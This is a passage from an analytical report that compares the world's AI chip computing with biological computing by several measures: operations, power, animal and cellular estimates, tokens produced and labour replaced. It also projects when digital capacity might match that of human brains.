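| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | early 2039 | 11 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | early 2046 | 18 years |

The last column shows the time from equality to Musk's other milestone, when only 1 per cent of total computing would be biological. Assuming a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, that milestone would come around the start of 2035 if the ratio keeps tripling, or in late 2036 at the lower rate.

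Those are almost exactly the dates on which chips would only just match humanity if a brain does 10^17. The dates nearly coincide because a brain estimate 100 times higher makes the ratio of digital to biological computing 100 times lower, which turns a ratio of 99 into about 1. So in 2035 someone could know where every chip in the world was and still be unable to tell whether machines had just matched human brains or brains did only 1 per cent of the total computing.

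### If spending stops growing

Growth in chip sales will slow at some point. Suppose sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, and spending on chips then stays at its 2027 level. If chips keep getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the capacity sold will still grow by about 30 per cent a year. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, matching 8.2 billion brains takes 4.1 billion H100e.

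| Year | H100e added | Stock at end of year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 million | 49 million | 0.012 |
| 2027 | 73 million | 120 million | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 160 million | 500 million | 0.12 |
| 2033 | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 0.33 |
| 2037 | 1 billion | 4.2 billion | 1.0 |

The crossing date moves from late 2031 to late 2037, or from late 2036 to about 2055 if a brain does 10^17 operations per second. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate therefore shifts the date by more than 17 years in this scenario, compared with five years under steady 2.5-fold growth.

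Retiring old chips makes little difference while sales grow 2.5-fold a year. But if spending stays flat, scrapping every chip after five years makes the ratio reach one about a year later. If chips also stopped getting more cost-effective, a five-year life would cap the stock at about 370 million H100e, and the ratio would stay at 0.09.

### Can anyone pay for it?

Epoch AI expected companies' capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. It argues that the leading AI developers can grow faster than the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, continuing their recent fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

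The crossing dates don't require fourfold growth, but the same problem arises at lower rates. If chips improve by 30 per cent a year, spending must nearly double each year (2.5/1.3 ≈ 1.9) for sales to grow 2.5-fold. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $14 trillion in 2031. If sales triple each year instead, spending reaches about $12 trillion in 2030. Even if spending only continues its recent growth of 70 per cent a year, the ratio reaches one in the autumn of 2032, when spending is also about $14 trillion a year. On all three paths, annual spending on AI chips and the buildings that house them ends up at more than a tenth of today's world output.

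A much faster fall in the price of computing would change this, but there is little sign of one so far. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, the chip customers spent the most on in late 2025, gave about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. The two chips came out about three years apart, so the improvement was close to 30 per cent a year. Google's TPU v6e was almost six times as cost-effective as the H100, but that figure compares what Google pays its suppliers with what Nvidia charges its customers.

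The companies paying for most of this already spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can spend more than that by borrowing or selling shares, but only while lenders and investors expect AI to earn the money back.

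### Electricity and factories

Epoch AI calculated that the first 15 million H100e would draw over 10 gigawatts at the chips alone, which is about 0.67 kilowatts each. Servers, networking and cooling typically bring a data centre's power needs to roughly twice those of its chips, or about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 4.1 billion H100e would need 5.5 terawatts. Sharma estimates that humanity's total power use, in every form, is about 20 terawatts.

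But chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025 and got about four times as much computing each time, so computing per watt rose by about a third each year. If that continues, a ratio of one would require about 1.4 terawatts in late 2030 or 1 terawatt in late 2031. That is 50 to 70 times the 20 gigawatts that the first 15 million H100e and their data centres needed. In the flat-spending case, chips have until 2037 to improve, and the requirement falls to about 180 gigawatts. That is still a lot of electricity, but utilities would have more than a decade to supply it.

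Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that, if earlier trends continued, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Reaching a ratio of one that year would take as much power as about 150 such supercomputers.

Construction plans suggest that the largest AI data centres will grow more slowly until early 2028 than they have recently. The record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The planned records rise about 2.2-fold a year, from 1.1 million H100e at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Growth could be faster if companies announce bigger sites for 2028, or slower if they finish the announced ones late. Matching the computing power of all human brains would take about 1,100 data centres the size of Hyperion.

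Manufacturing is also a limit, though output can jump suddenly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom doubled the computing capacity of its TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 with only about 65 per cent more chips, because the newer ones were more powerful.

Matching 8.2 billion brains would take 1.6 billion chips like Nvidia's B200, and Nvidia had shipped only about three million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Better chips will reduce the number needed, but suppliers would still have to expand on a scale that no one has yet financed.

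### The case for continued growth

The best reason to expect more growth is that customers want more computing than they can get. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even as the stock of chips kept growing rapidly. If chipmakers had built too many, prices should have fallen.

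The customers also have more money to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. This is strong evidence of demand but weaker evidence about total supply, because part of the growth comes from renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

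The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, in line with what Epoch AI had projected, so a forecast made then that spending couldn't multiply again would have been wrong.

That argument is harder to extend to 2031. A handful of very profitable companies could raise spending from $250 billion to $1 trillion, but they and their lenders don't have the money to raise it to $14 trillion. The money would have to come from a world economy that AI had already made much larger. This may happen, since AI systems that can do most human work could be worth far more than $14 trillion a year. But a crossing date of 2030 or 2031 depends on that economic transformation happening first. Without it, growth probably slows before the end of the decade, and the late 2030s are a better guess for the crossing date if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

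## Energy, animals and cells as alternative measures

Every crossing date so far depends on how many operations per second a brain performs, which nobody can measure directly. Power is easier to measure. A brain runs on about 20 watts and every chip has a rated power, so comparing them by power requires no theory of what neurons do.

### The power ratio

At 20 watts each, 8.2 billion human brains use 164 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. This is the chips' total rated power multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. The chips alone account for about 12 gigawatts, so the ratio of digital to biological power is 12/164, or about 0.07.

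That is 15 times the ratio of 0.005 that comes from counting operations. The two are related by efficiency:

power ratio = computing ratio × (operations per joule in a brain / operations per joule in a chip)

A brain that does 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. The chips do 4 × 10^22 operations per second on 12 gigawatts, or 3.3 × 10^12 per joule, a fifteenth as many. If a brain does only 10^13 operations per second, the chips are about seven times as efficient, and the digital-to-biological power ratio is lower than the computing ratio of 0.5. The two ratios are equal if a brain does about 7 × 10^13 operations per second.

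Business Today (2026) reports almost the same power figures from Stanford's AI Index, 29.6 gigawatts for AI data centres and 11.8 for their chips, and describes them as power in use. But the first figure is about 2.5 times the second, so these probably also come from Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes every chip is running at full power.

The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres as 155 terawatt-hours, an average of 18 gigawatts. This average is lower than 30 gigawatts partly because many of the chips arrived late in the year.

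Comparing the power used by whole data centres with the power used by brains alone understates the biological side, because the heart, lungs and gut do for a brain roughly what cooling and power supply do for chips. A whole human body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to about 820 gigawatts for all humans.

| Digital side, 2025 | Gigawatts | Ratio to human brains | Ratio to human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
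| AI chips, rated power | 12 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| AI chips and their data centres, rated power | 30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| AI-focused data centres, average use | 18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| All data centres, average use (IEA) | 55 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| All data centres and cryptocurrency mining (S&P Global) | 90 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The fairest comparisons are between chips and brains, with a ratio of 0.07, and between AI data centres and bodies, with a ratio of 0.02 to 0.04. The last row uses a rival estimate from S&P of 788 terawatt-hours. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the difference between this estimate and the IEA's total to cryptocurrency mining, and the rest probably to method, because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily owners use it.

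### What watts can show

The power ratio is known more accurately than any other number in this subject, but it is a poor measure of thinking. If every chip needed twice as much electricity to do the same work, the ratio would double.

People have often tried to estimate operations from power use. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, converted this figure into operations. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for a brain. The AI chips of 2025 could perform that many on about 120 megawatts.

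In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing from its energy use. He assumed 10 watts of usable power and 5 × 10^-15 joules for each hop a signal makes between gaps in a nerve fibre's insulation, which gives 2 × 10^15 hops per second. This is close to the central value of 10^15 operations per second only if each hop counts as one operation. Sandberg says that assuming some number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

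Much of the brain's power isn't used for signalling. According to figures Sandberg cites, spikes use about 13 per cent and releasing and recycling chemical messengers about 1 per cent, while keeping cells at their resting voltage uses 38 per cent. Counting only signalling would cut the brains' total to 23 gigawatts and raise the ratio to 0.5, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude the power that chips waste.

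### Growth in power

Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, compared with every seven months for computing capacity. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is enough power to run 52 million human brains, about the population of South Korea.

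The IEA's figures show even slower growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, while the stock of AI chips nearly tripled. Better efficiency explains only part of the gap, because these data centres also contain ordinary servers and new chips can take months to start running.

The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that a newer outlook also projects demand roughly doubling by then. AI-focused data centres would use about 53 gigawatts, a third of what all human brains combined use.

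This forecast is hard to reconcile with a crossing date of late 2030, which would require about 1,400 gigawatts at 10^15 operations per second per brain. Some critics think the IEA is too conservative about AI, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends recent trends and projects only 100 gigawatts for American AI data centres by the end of the decade. If the United States still has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity then, the world total would be about 140 gigawatts. If computing per watt grows by a third each year, that would power about 390 million H100e, giving a computing ratio of about 0.1. The scenario in which spending stops growing after 2027 gives nearly the same ratio for 2030, so the electricity forecasts favour the later crossing dates.

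### Other animals

Musk's term "biological compute", taken literally, includes every animal with a nervous system. The best-known estimate of their combined computing comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment in evolution and that the average one did about as much computing as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s.

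The ratio of 2025 chips to that total is 0.004, only slightly lower than the ratio for humans alone, whose brains come to 8.2 × 10^24 at the central value. Adding the two totals lowers the ratio to 0.002.

Including all the world's worms and insects only halves the ratio because the estimate assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, which is low if computation is proportional to the number of neurons. A human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 12,000 operations per second for each neuron. At that rate, the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* would perform 3.5 million. The total for 10^21 worms would then be 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP/s, and the ratio would fall to 0.00001.

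Synapse counts support Cotra's figure. The worm has only about 7,000 synapses, or roughly 20 per neuron, while a human neuron has thousands. If a human brain does 10^15 operations per second, it does between one and ten per synapse per second. At that rate, the worm does 7,000 to 70,000 operations per second. Since Carlsmith's main method also counts signals at synapses, 10^25 fits the central brain value better than the higher total does.

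Measured by neuron count, most of the world's nervous tissue is in tiny animals. By a common estimate, there are 20 quadrillion ants. If each has about 250,000 neurons, ants have about seven times as many neurons as all humans combined.

These operations are at least the right kind to count, because a worm's neurons, like a person's, take in information and control behaviour. But 10^21 worms can't pool their neurons to work on a single task. Adding them up made sense for Cotra, who wanted an upper bound on the computing needed to develop human-level AI by repeating evolution. Natural selection acts on all the animals at once, so all their computing counts towards the search. Over 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), 10^25 FLOP/s adds up to 10^41 operations. The AI chips of 2025 would take 80 billion years at full speed to do as many. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that even this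 may be too low, because a repeat of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment.

### Chemical reactions

In *Natural Intelligence* (2025), Seth Lloyd and Michele Reilly of MIT define a unit of biological computation below the level of the neuron. A "bio-op" is an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as a chemical bond forming or breaking during metabolism, or a messenger molecule binding to a receptor at a synapse.

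They estimate the rate from energy use. A human body uses about 100 watts, and they guess that 1 to 10 per cent of this goes directly into bio-ops, which use 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). They conclude that one body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second. They give the same range for all the world's computers, based on 10 to 100 billion processors doing 10 to 100 billion operations per second each. They also write that one person has more processing power than all the world's data centres.

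The arithmetic doesn't support this. One watt at one electronvolt per bio-op pays for 6 × 10^18 per second, and ten watts at a tenth of an electronvolt for 6 × 10^20. Both results are more than ten times lower than the published figures. The computer estimate is also too low, since the rated capacity of AI chips alone had already passed 10^22 operations per second by the end of 2024. On the corrected figures, the chips of 2025 did between 60 and 6,000 times as many operations as one body. (The paper also has American data centres using half a terawatt, about nine times the IEA's average for the whole world.)

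Even then, the units don't match. Lloyd and Reilly describe a computer's logical operation as the switching of a transistor, but in their total they count whole processor operations, each of which takes many switches. A large AI chip has around 10^11 transistors and runs at more than 10^9 cycles per second. If 1 per cent of the transistors switch in each cycle, that is 10^18 switches per second per chip, and 10^25 for ten million chips.

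For the brain, they multiply 10^11 neurons by ten spikes per second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 messenger molecules per synapse to get 10^19 bio-ops per second. This is 10,000 times the central value for a brain, mostly because they count every molecule in a signal separately. Ten spikes per second is also well above the rate Lennie's energy calculations allow.

The estimate for all life on Earth starts from the 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight that photosynthesis captures and arrives at 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second. The arithmetic is correct here, and the ratio of digital to biological computing is then between 4 × 10^-13 and 4 × 10^-11.

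### Copying and reading DNA

A narrower count includes only the handling of genetic information. *the singularity* (2025), a post on the astronomy blog oklo.org, repeats an estimate from 2014 for the copying of DNA when cells divide:

- Life produces about 10^18 grams of new wet biomass a year. At a nanogram per cell, this is 10^27 cells.
- Each new cell requires copying about a billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, at about ten bit operations each.
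- The total is 10^37 bit operations a year, or 3 × 10^29 per second.

The post assumes that all the world's computers are equivalent to 30 million H100s and that each FLOP is equivalent to 100 bit operations. That gives 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second. The biosphere performs 50,000 times as many, so the ratio of digital to biological computing is 0.00002. This comparison is more careful than Lloyd and Reilly's because it converts FLOPs to bit operations.

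The post suggests that the biosphere's lead may not last long. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would close a 50,000-fold gap in about 12 years. But running 50,000 times as many AI chips as in 2025, at their present efficiency, would take 1,500 terawatts, about 75 times all the power humanity uses.

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, count transcription, the step in which a cell reads its DNA to make RNA. They first estimate how much DNA exists by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size, for a total of (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10^37 base pairs, mostly in plants and microbes. Rougher estimates from soil, water and organic carbon range from 1 × 10^37 to 6 × 10^37, so this part of the work looks reliable.

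They then multiply by 30 bases per second, a typical speed of transcription, to get about 10^39 "nucleotide operations per second". This assumes that cells read all their DNA at once, which they never do. In an active population of the bacterium *E. coli*, cells read about 25 per cent of their genes at a time, and Landenmark and colleagues expect much less in nature. Also, 30 bases per second is the speed of a single enzyme, so applying it to every base pair assumes an enzyme on each one, but each enzyme is dozens of base pairs long.

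The figure of 10^39 is therefore a maximum that cannot be reached. The abstract gives a far more cautious figure, with speeds "exceeding" 10^24. The ratio of the chips' computing to biological computing would be 4 × 10^-17 using 10^39 and 0.04 using 10^24.

### Messages

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, count only the information that passes between organisms, not what happens inside them. They start with the 7 × 10^29 microbes that live packed together in films. Each has about six neighbours, signals 0.4 per cent of the time, and sends 10^-4 bits per second to each neighbour, which gives a total of 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second. The figures for signalling time and bit rate are little better than guesses, and measured rates for *E. coli* in other settings are up to 100 times higher than the rate used here.

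The measure for technology is internet traffic, projected at about 1.2 × 10^15 bits per second in 2022, or 7 × 10^-10 of the rate for microbes. If traffic keeps growing by 26 per cent a year, it will overtake the microbial rate around 2113.

They also estimate how much information human conversation carries. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so if each of eight billion people talks to ten others for a tenth of the time, the total is 3 × 10^11 bits per second. The internet therefore carries about 4,000 times as much information as all human conversation, though few people would conclude that it does that much more thinking. A film streaming at five million bits per second counts for as much as 130,000 people each talking to one listener.

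### Do cells compute?

Lloyd and Reilly defend the wide count on the grounds that every molecule holds information in its composition and shape, and every reaction changes that information. Signals at synapses are also chemical, so anyone who counts them as operations needs a reason to leave out the chemistry in a liver cell. Cells also process information in sophisticated ways, such as finding and repairing errors in their own DNA, and Lloyd and Reilly doubt that AI will soon match this.

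Landenmark and colleagues also want to use their wide count to measure what the living world loses when species and habitats disappear, which a count of species captures poorly. The post on oklo.org supports its figures by noting that forests are still easy to find on Google Earth and data centres are hard to find. That seems about right as a measure of how much of the planet each occupies.

A kettle that boils away a gram of water per second breaks more than 10^22 hydrogen bonds per second, as many as the highest figure Lloyd and Reilly give for a human body. Their definition of a bio-op excludes the kettle because its bonds have no biological function. For most bio-ops, that function is keeping an organism alive. Lloyd and Reilly calculate the number of bio-ops by dividing watts by the energy of a bond, so the count for a body or a biosphere is a measurement of power in different units.

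Synapses are more relevant to AI than liver cells are, because people use the signals in their brains to write, plan and prove theorems, and a chip with the right software can do those jobs instead. A chip cannot do a liver enzyme's work by multiplying numbers, and nobody can use a forest's DNA copying to translate a letter. So although counting molecular operations lowers the ratio, the result has almost no bearing on whether machines are overtaking human thought.

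The figures in the next table are for the end of 2025, except for the DNA-copying row, which uses the oklo.org post's mid-2025 estimate, and the two rows on messages, which use 2022 figures.

| What is counted | Digital | Biological | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic and human conversation, bits per second | 1.2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^11 | about 4,000 |
| Power of AI chips and human brains | 12 GW | 164 GW | 0.07 |
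| Power of AI data centres and human bodies | 30 GW | 820 GW | 0.04 |
| Operations in human brains, at 10^15 each | 4 × 10^22 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 0.005 |
| Operations in all nervous systems, Cotra's estimate | 4 × 10^22 | 10^25 | 0.004 |
| The same, at the human rate per neuron | 4 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 0.00001 |
| Bit operations in copying DNA | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^29 | 0.00002 |
| Bio-ops in all human bodies, corrected | 4 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^-9 to 8 × 10^-7 |
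| Internet traffic and messages between microbes, bits per second | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^-10 |
| Bio-ops in all life | 4 × 10^22 | 10^33 to 10^35 | 4 × 10^-13 to 4 × 10^-11 |
| Transcription of all DNA at once | 4 × 10^22 | 10^39 | 4 × 10^-17 |

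## Words produced and labour replaced as alternative measures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 9 February 2024 that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all the people on Earth about 100 trillion, a ratio of 0.001 (post reproduced by OrissaPOST). Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*, put OpenAI's output at roughly 13 words a day for every person alive.

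Counting words requires no theory of neurons, and it measures what AI systems produce instead of what their chips could do. The ratio can also change quickly. *Output per frontier AI model* lists OpenAI's GPT-3 as writing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, so the company's output grew about 22-fold in three years. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that ChatGPT would at some point "say more words a day than all humans say" if its growth continued, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025).

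Altman's figure for humanity seems about right. Thompson (2026) estimates that a person produces about 16,000 words a day, of which about 13,000 are spoken and 3,000 are typed or otherwise written. The speech figure comes from a 2024 replication with 2,197 participants, which lowered Mehl and colleagues' 2007 estimate of about 16,000 spoken words. For 8.3 billion people, Thompson's total is 133 trillion words a day, or about 176 trillion tokens.

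### Tokens read and tokens written

AI companies usually report how many tokens they process, including what a model reads and what it writes. Thompson records Google processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion a quarter for all providers worldwide. Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026) gives totals for China and for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The most recent figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, covers only outside developers who use its models directly. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October.

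| What is counted | When in 2026 | Tokens a day, read and written |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May | 107 trillion |
| All providers worldwide | estimate cited in May | about 440 trillion |
| All providers in China | end of June | 500 trillion |
| ByteDance | mid-year | 180 trillion |
| Google's outside developers | October | 46 trillion |

These rows overlap, so adding them would count some tokens twice. Companies also count different things. Huxiu reports that a broad and a narrow count for the same company can differ almost fourfold. China's total for June is higher than the worldwide estimate cited a month earlier, probably because usage is growing fast and the two figures count different things.

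AI handled 440 trillion tokens a day, two and a half times as many as people spoke and wrote. The human figure leaves out what people read and heard, so a fair comparison would include only the tokens that AI wrote. That number depends on how many tokens a model reads for each one it writes. Thompson assumes three when a company gives only a total. Epoch AI assumes eight for general use and 25 for typical coding agents.

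| Tokens read per token written | Tokens written a day, out of 440 trillion | Ratio to human output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 trillion | 0.6 |
| 8 | 49 trillion | 0.3 |
| 25 | 17 trillion | 0.1 |

In the spring of 2026, AI was probably still writing less than people were saying and writing, but it may have caught up since. Exponential View's total had been growing about tenfold a year. Google's developer traffic has grown more slowly. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put it at 16 billion tokens a minute, and it doubled over the next six months. At those two rates, output would grow by a factor of 3.2 or 2 in half a year. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, AI's output in late November was 0.6 to 0.9 times humanity's. If they read only three, AI had overtaken humanity by then. Thompson had projected that this would happen by June.

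The true number is probably higher than three, because agents read far more than they write. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies, agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens by November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) explains that agents call a model many times to finish one task and reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times. An agent that makes 100 calls and writes 1,000 new tokens in each writes 100,000 tokens in total. If it rereads everything it has written so far at every call, it reads 4.95 million tokens, almost 50 for each one written. This helps explain how OpenRouter's weekly traffic could rise from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year.

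Even written tokens are a poor match for human speech. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Thompson says this takes 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query, but his figure for people excludes thinking. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this came to about a million written tokens per employee per day, almost 50 times what a person says and writes. That does not mean the models did the work of 50 people for each employee.

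The value of a token also varies greatly. According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year at their current rate, while ByteDance's AI business earns about $4 billion, even though ByteDance handles far more tokens than the two American companies sell to developers.

### Why people look small

The ratio of AI to human output is much higher when measured in words than in operations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could write 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran the language model Kimi K2.6 and it read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. The rate falls to 6 billion if the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and to 500 million if it reads 128,000. People produce about 2 billion tokens a second. These chips alone could therefore produce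 between a quarter and ten times as many tokens as all of humanity, when the ratio of digital to biological operations was only 0.005.

The gap arises because very little of a brain's work produces words. A person produces about 21,000 tokens a day, or one every four seconds. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, it uses 4 × 10^15 operations per token. The Blackwell chips amount to about 8 million H100e, so at 20 billion tokens a second they use 8 × 10^11 operations per token, about 5,000 times fewer than a brain.

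Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, turned this contrast into a measure:

embodiment factor = computing power / rate of communication

A desktop computer did about 10^10 operations per second and could send about 10^9 bits per second, so its embodiment factor, the ratio of computing to communication, was 10. For a person, Lawrence used the IBM group's estimate that simulating a brain takes 10^18 operations per second. He took 60 bits per second as the fastest rate of talking or reading and rounded it up to 100, which gives a factor of 10^16. A lower estimate of 10^15 operations per second would still give 10^13.

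Lawrence thinks people make up for the narrow channel by modelling one another. In one of his examples, someone comes home to a partner whose mother is seriously ill and silently starts making the partner's favourite hot drink. When the partner hears the kettle boil, she realises that the other person knows. Hardly any information has passed between them, but neither could have understood the exchange without knowing the other well.

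The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later proposed an even lower rate, about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the brain handles much more than 10 bits per second, because that estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. A typist's brain also has to coordinate the muscles of the hands and arms, which a count of letters doesn't measure. They are right that the figure is too low for everything a nervous system does, but the objection matters less for comparing text, because a word count is meant to exclude movement.

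The figures of 10 and 60 bits per second don't measure how much thinking a person does. A surgeon who tells a colleague whether to operate sends one bit, even if the decision took an hour and drew on twenty years of experience. A chatbot can write a thousand words answering the same question.

### Converting chips into workers

Another approach is to estimate how much human work a chip can replace. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated in 2025 that half an hour on an H100 does as much as an hour of expert work, on tasks that models could already do. The estimate uses a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which people and models did the same software tasks. By Milkweed's reading, $80 of AI use at list prices replaced about 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. That would rent an H100 on Amazon's cloud for about half an hour, which implies a rental price of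 about $12 an hour.

METR's own finding is less precise. More than 80 per cent of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as an engineer paid $143.61 an hour, or less than $14.36 per hour of work. Both $6 and $12 are consistent with that limit. The finding also leaves out failed runs. If half of all attempts fail and cost as much as the successful ones, the cost of each success doubles.

Milkweed also cites a paper on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which agents cost about $123 per eight-hour run and a human expert about $1,855. At $15 an hour, that is 1.3 hours on an H100 for each hour of the agent's run, well over twice Milkweed's figure. An agent also doesn't necessarily finish in eight hours what an expert would.

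Prices measure chip time only indirectly. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges for its GPT models is gross profit, which would halve the computing each dollar buys. The estimate also depends on the rental price, since $6 pays for two hours on an H100 at $3 an hour but only half an hour at $12.

Counting tokens avoids these problems. An average RE-Bench run read 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000, or 58 read for each one written. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply that one H100e running Kimi K2.6 can write about 750 tokens a second when it reads 25,000 for every 1,000 it writes, and about 60 a second when it reads 128,000 for every 1,000. At those speeds, writing 499,000 tokens takes between 11 minutes and 2.2 hours, or 1.4 to 17 minutes of chip time for each hour of the run. Milkweed's figure of half an hour therefore looks too high for a model this efficient, but this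 check is also rough because the RE-Bench agents ran on earlier models.

If Milkweed's figure is right, an H100 does two hours of expert work every hour, and the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could do 40 million hours of work per hour. Milkweed calculated that 4 million H100e could do 8 million hours of work per hour, compared this with about a billion knowledge workers, and concluded that AI could replace around 1 per cent of them.

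That comparison understates AI's share, because chips can work all 168 hours of the week and most people work about 40. Averaged over the week, about 240 million of a billion people are working at any moment. Milkweed's 8 million is therefore about 3 per cent of knowledge work, and 40 million is about 17 per cent. Both percentages assume that every chip does nothing else and that models can do every task, which Milkweed also assumed for the sake of argument.

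### Two unrelated 40 millions

Counting operations also gives 40 million, as the number of brain-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure. Both calculations multiply the same 20 million H100e by two. In the operations count, the two is an H100's rated speed divided by 10^15 operations per second, while in the other calculation it is a $12 rental price divided by $6 of AI use.

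A rental price of $3 would reduce the 40 million hours of work to 10 million, and using the RE-Bench costs would reduce them to about 16 million, but neither change would be evidence about brains. The match also depends on the choice of unit, because it would take 168 million people working 40 hours a week to supply 40 million hours of work per hour. The labour figure covers only tasks that models could already do in 2025, whereas a brain-equivalent is supposed to be enough for everything a brain does.

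### More work from the same computing

The two figures will also diverge, because the same amount of computing keeps doing more work. Epoch AI puts growth in the year to November 2026 at 4.6-fold for capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold for raw computing, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued for five years, each unit would support about 17 times as much.

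Faster memory probably explains much of this. Epoch AI finds that the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. In May it had estimated that capacity for a fixed model and a fixed length of text was growing more slowly, by a factor of 3.4 a year. It expected arithmetic speed to become the limit in the long run, so the extra gain from memory may not last.

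Better models also save computing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that prices at equal performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. A more recent talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, puts the fall at 10- to 100-fold within six to eighteen months.

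These figures are prices, which can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Computing per dollar improves by only about 30 per cent a year, so even when prices fall ninefold in a year, cheaper chips leave about a sevenfold fall unexplained. Smaller models, better software and fuller use of each chip probably account for most of that, but we can't tell how much from prices alone.

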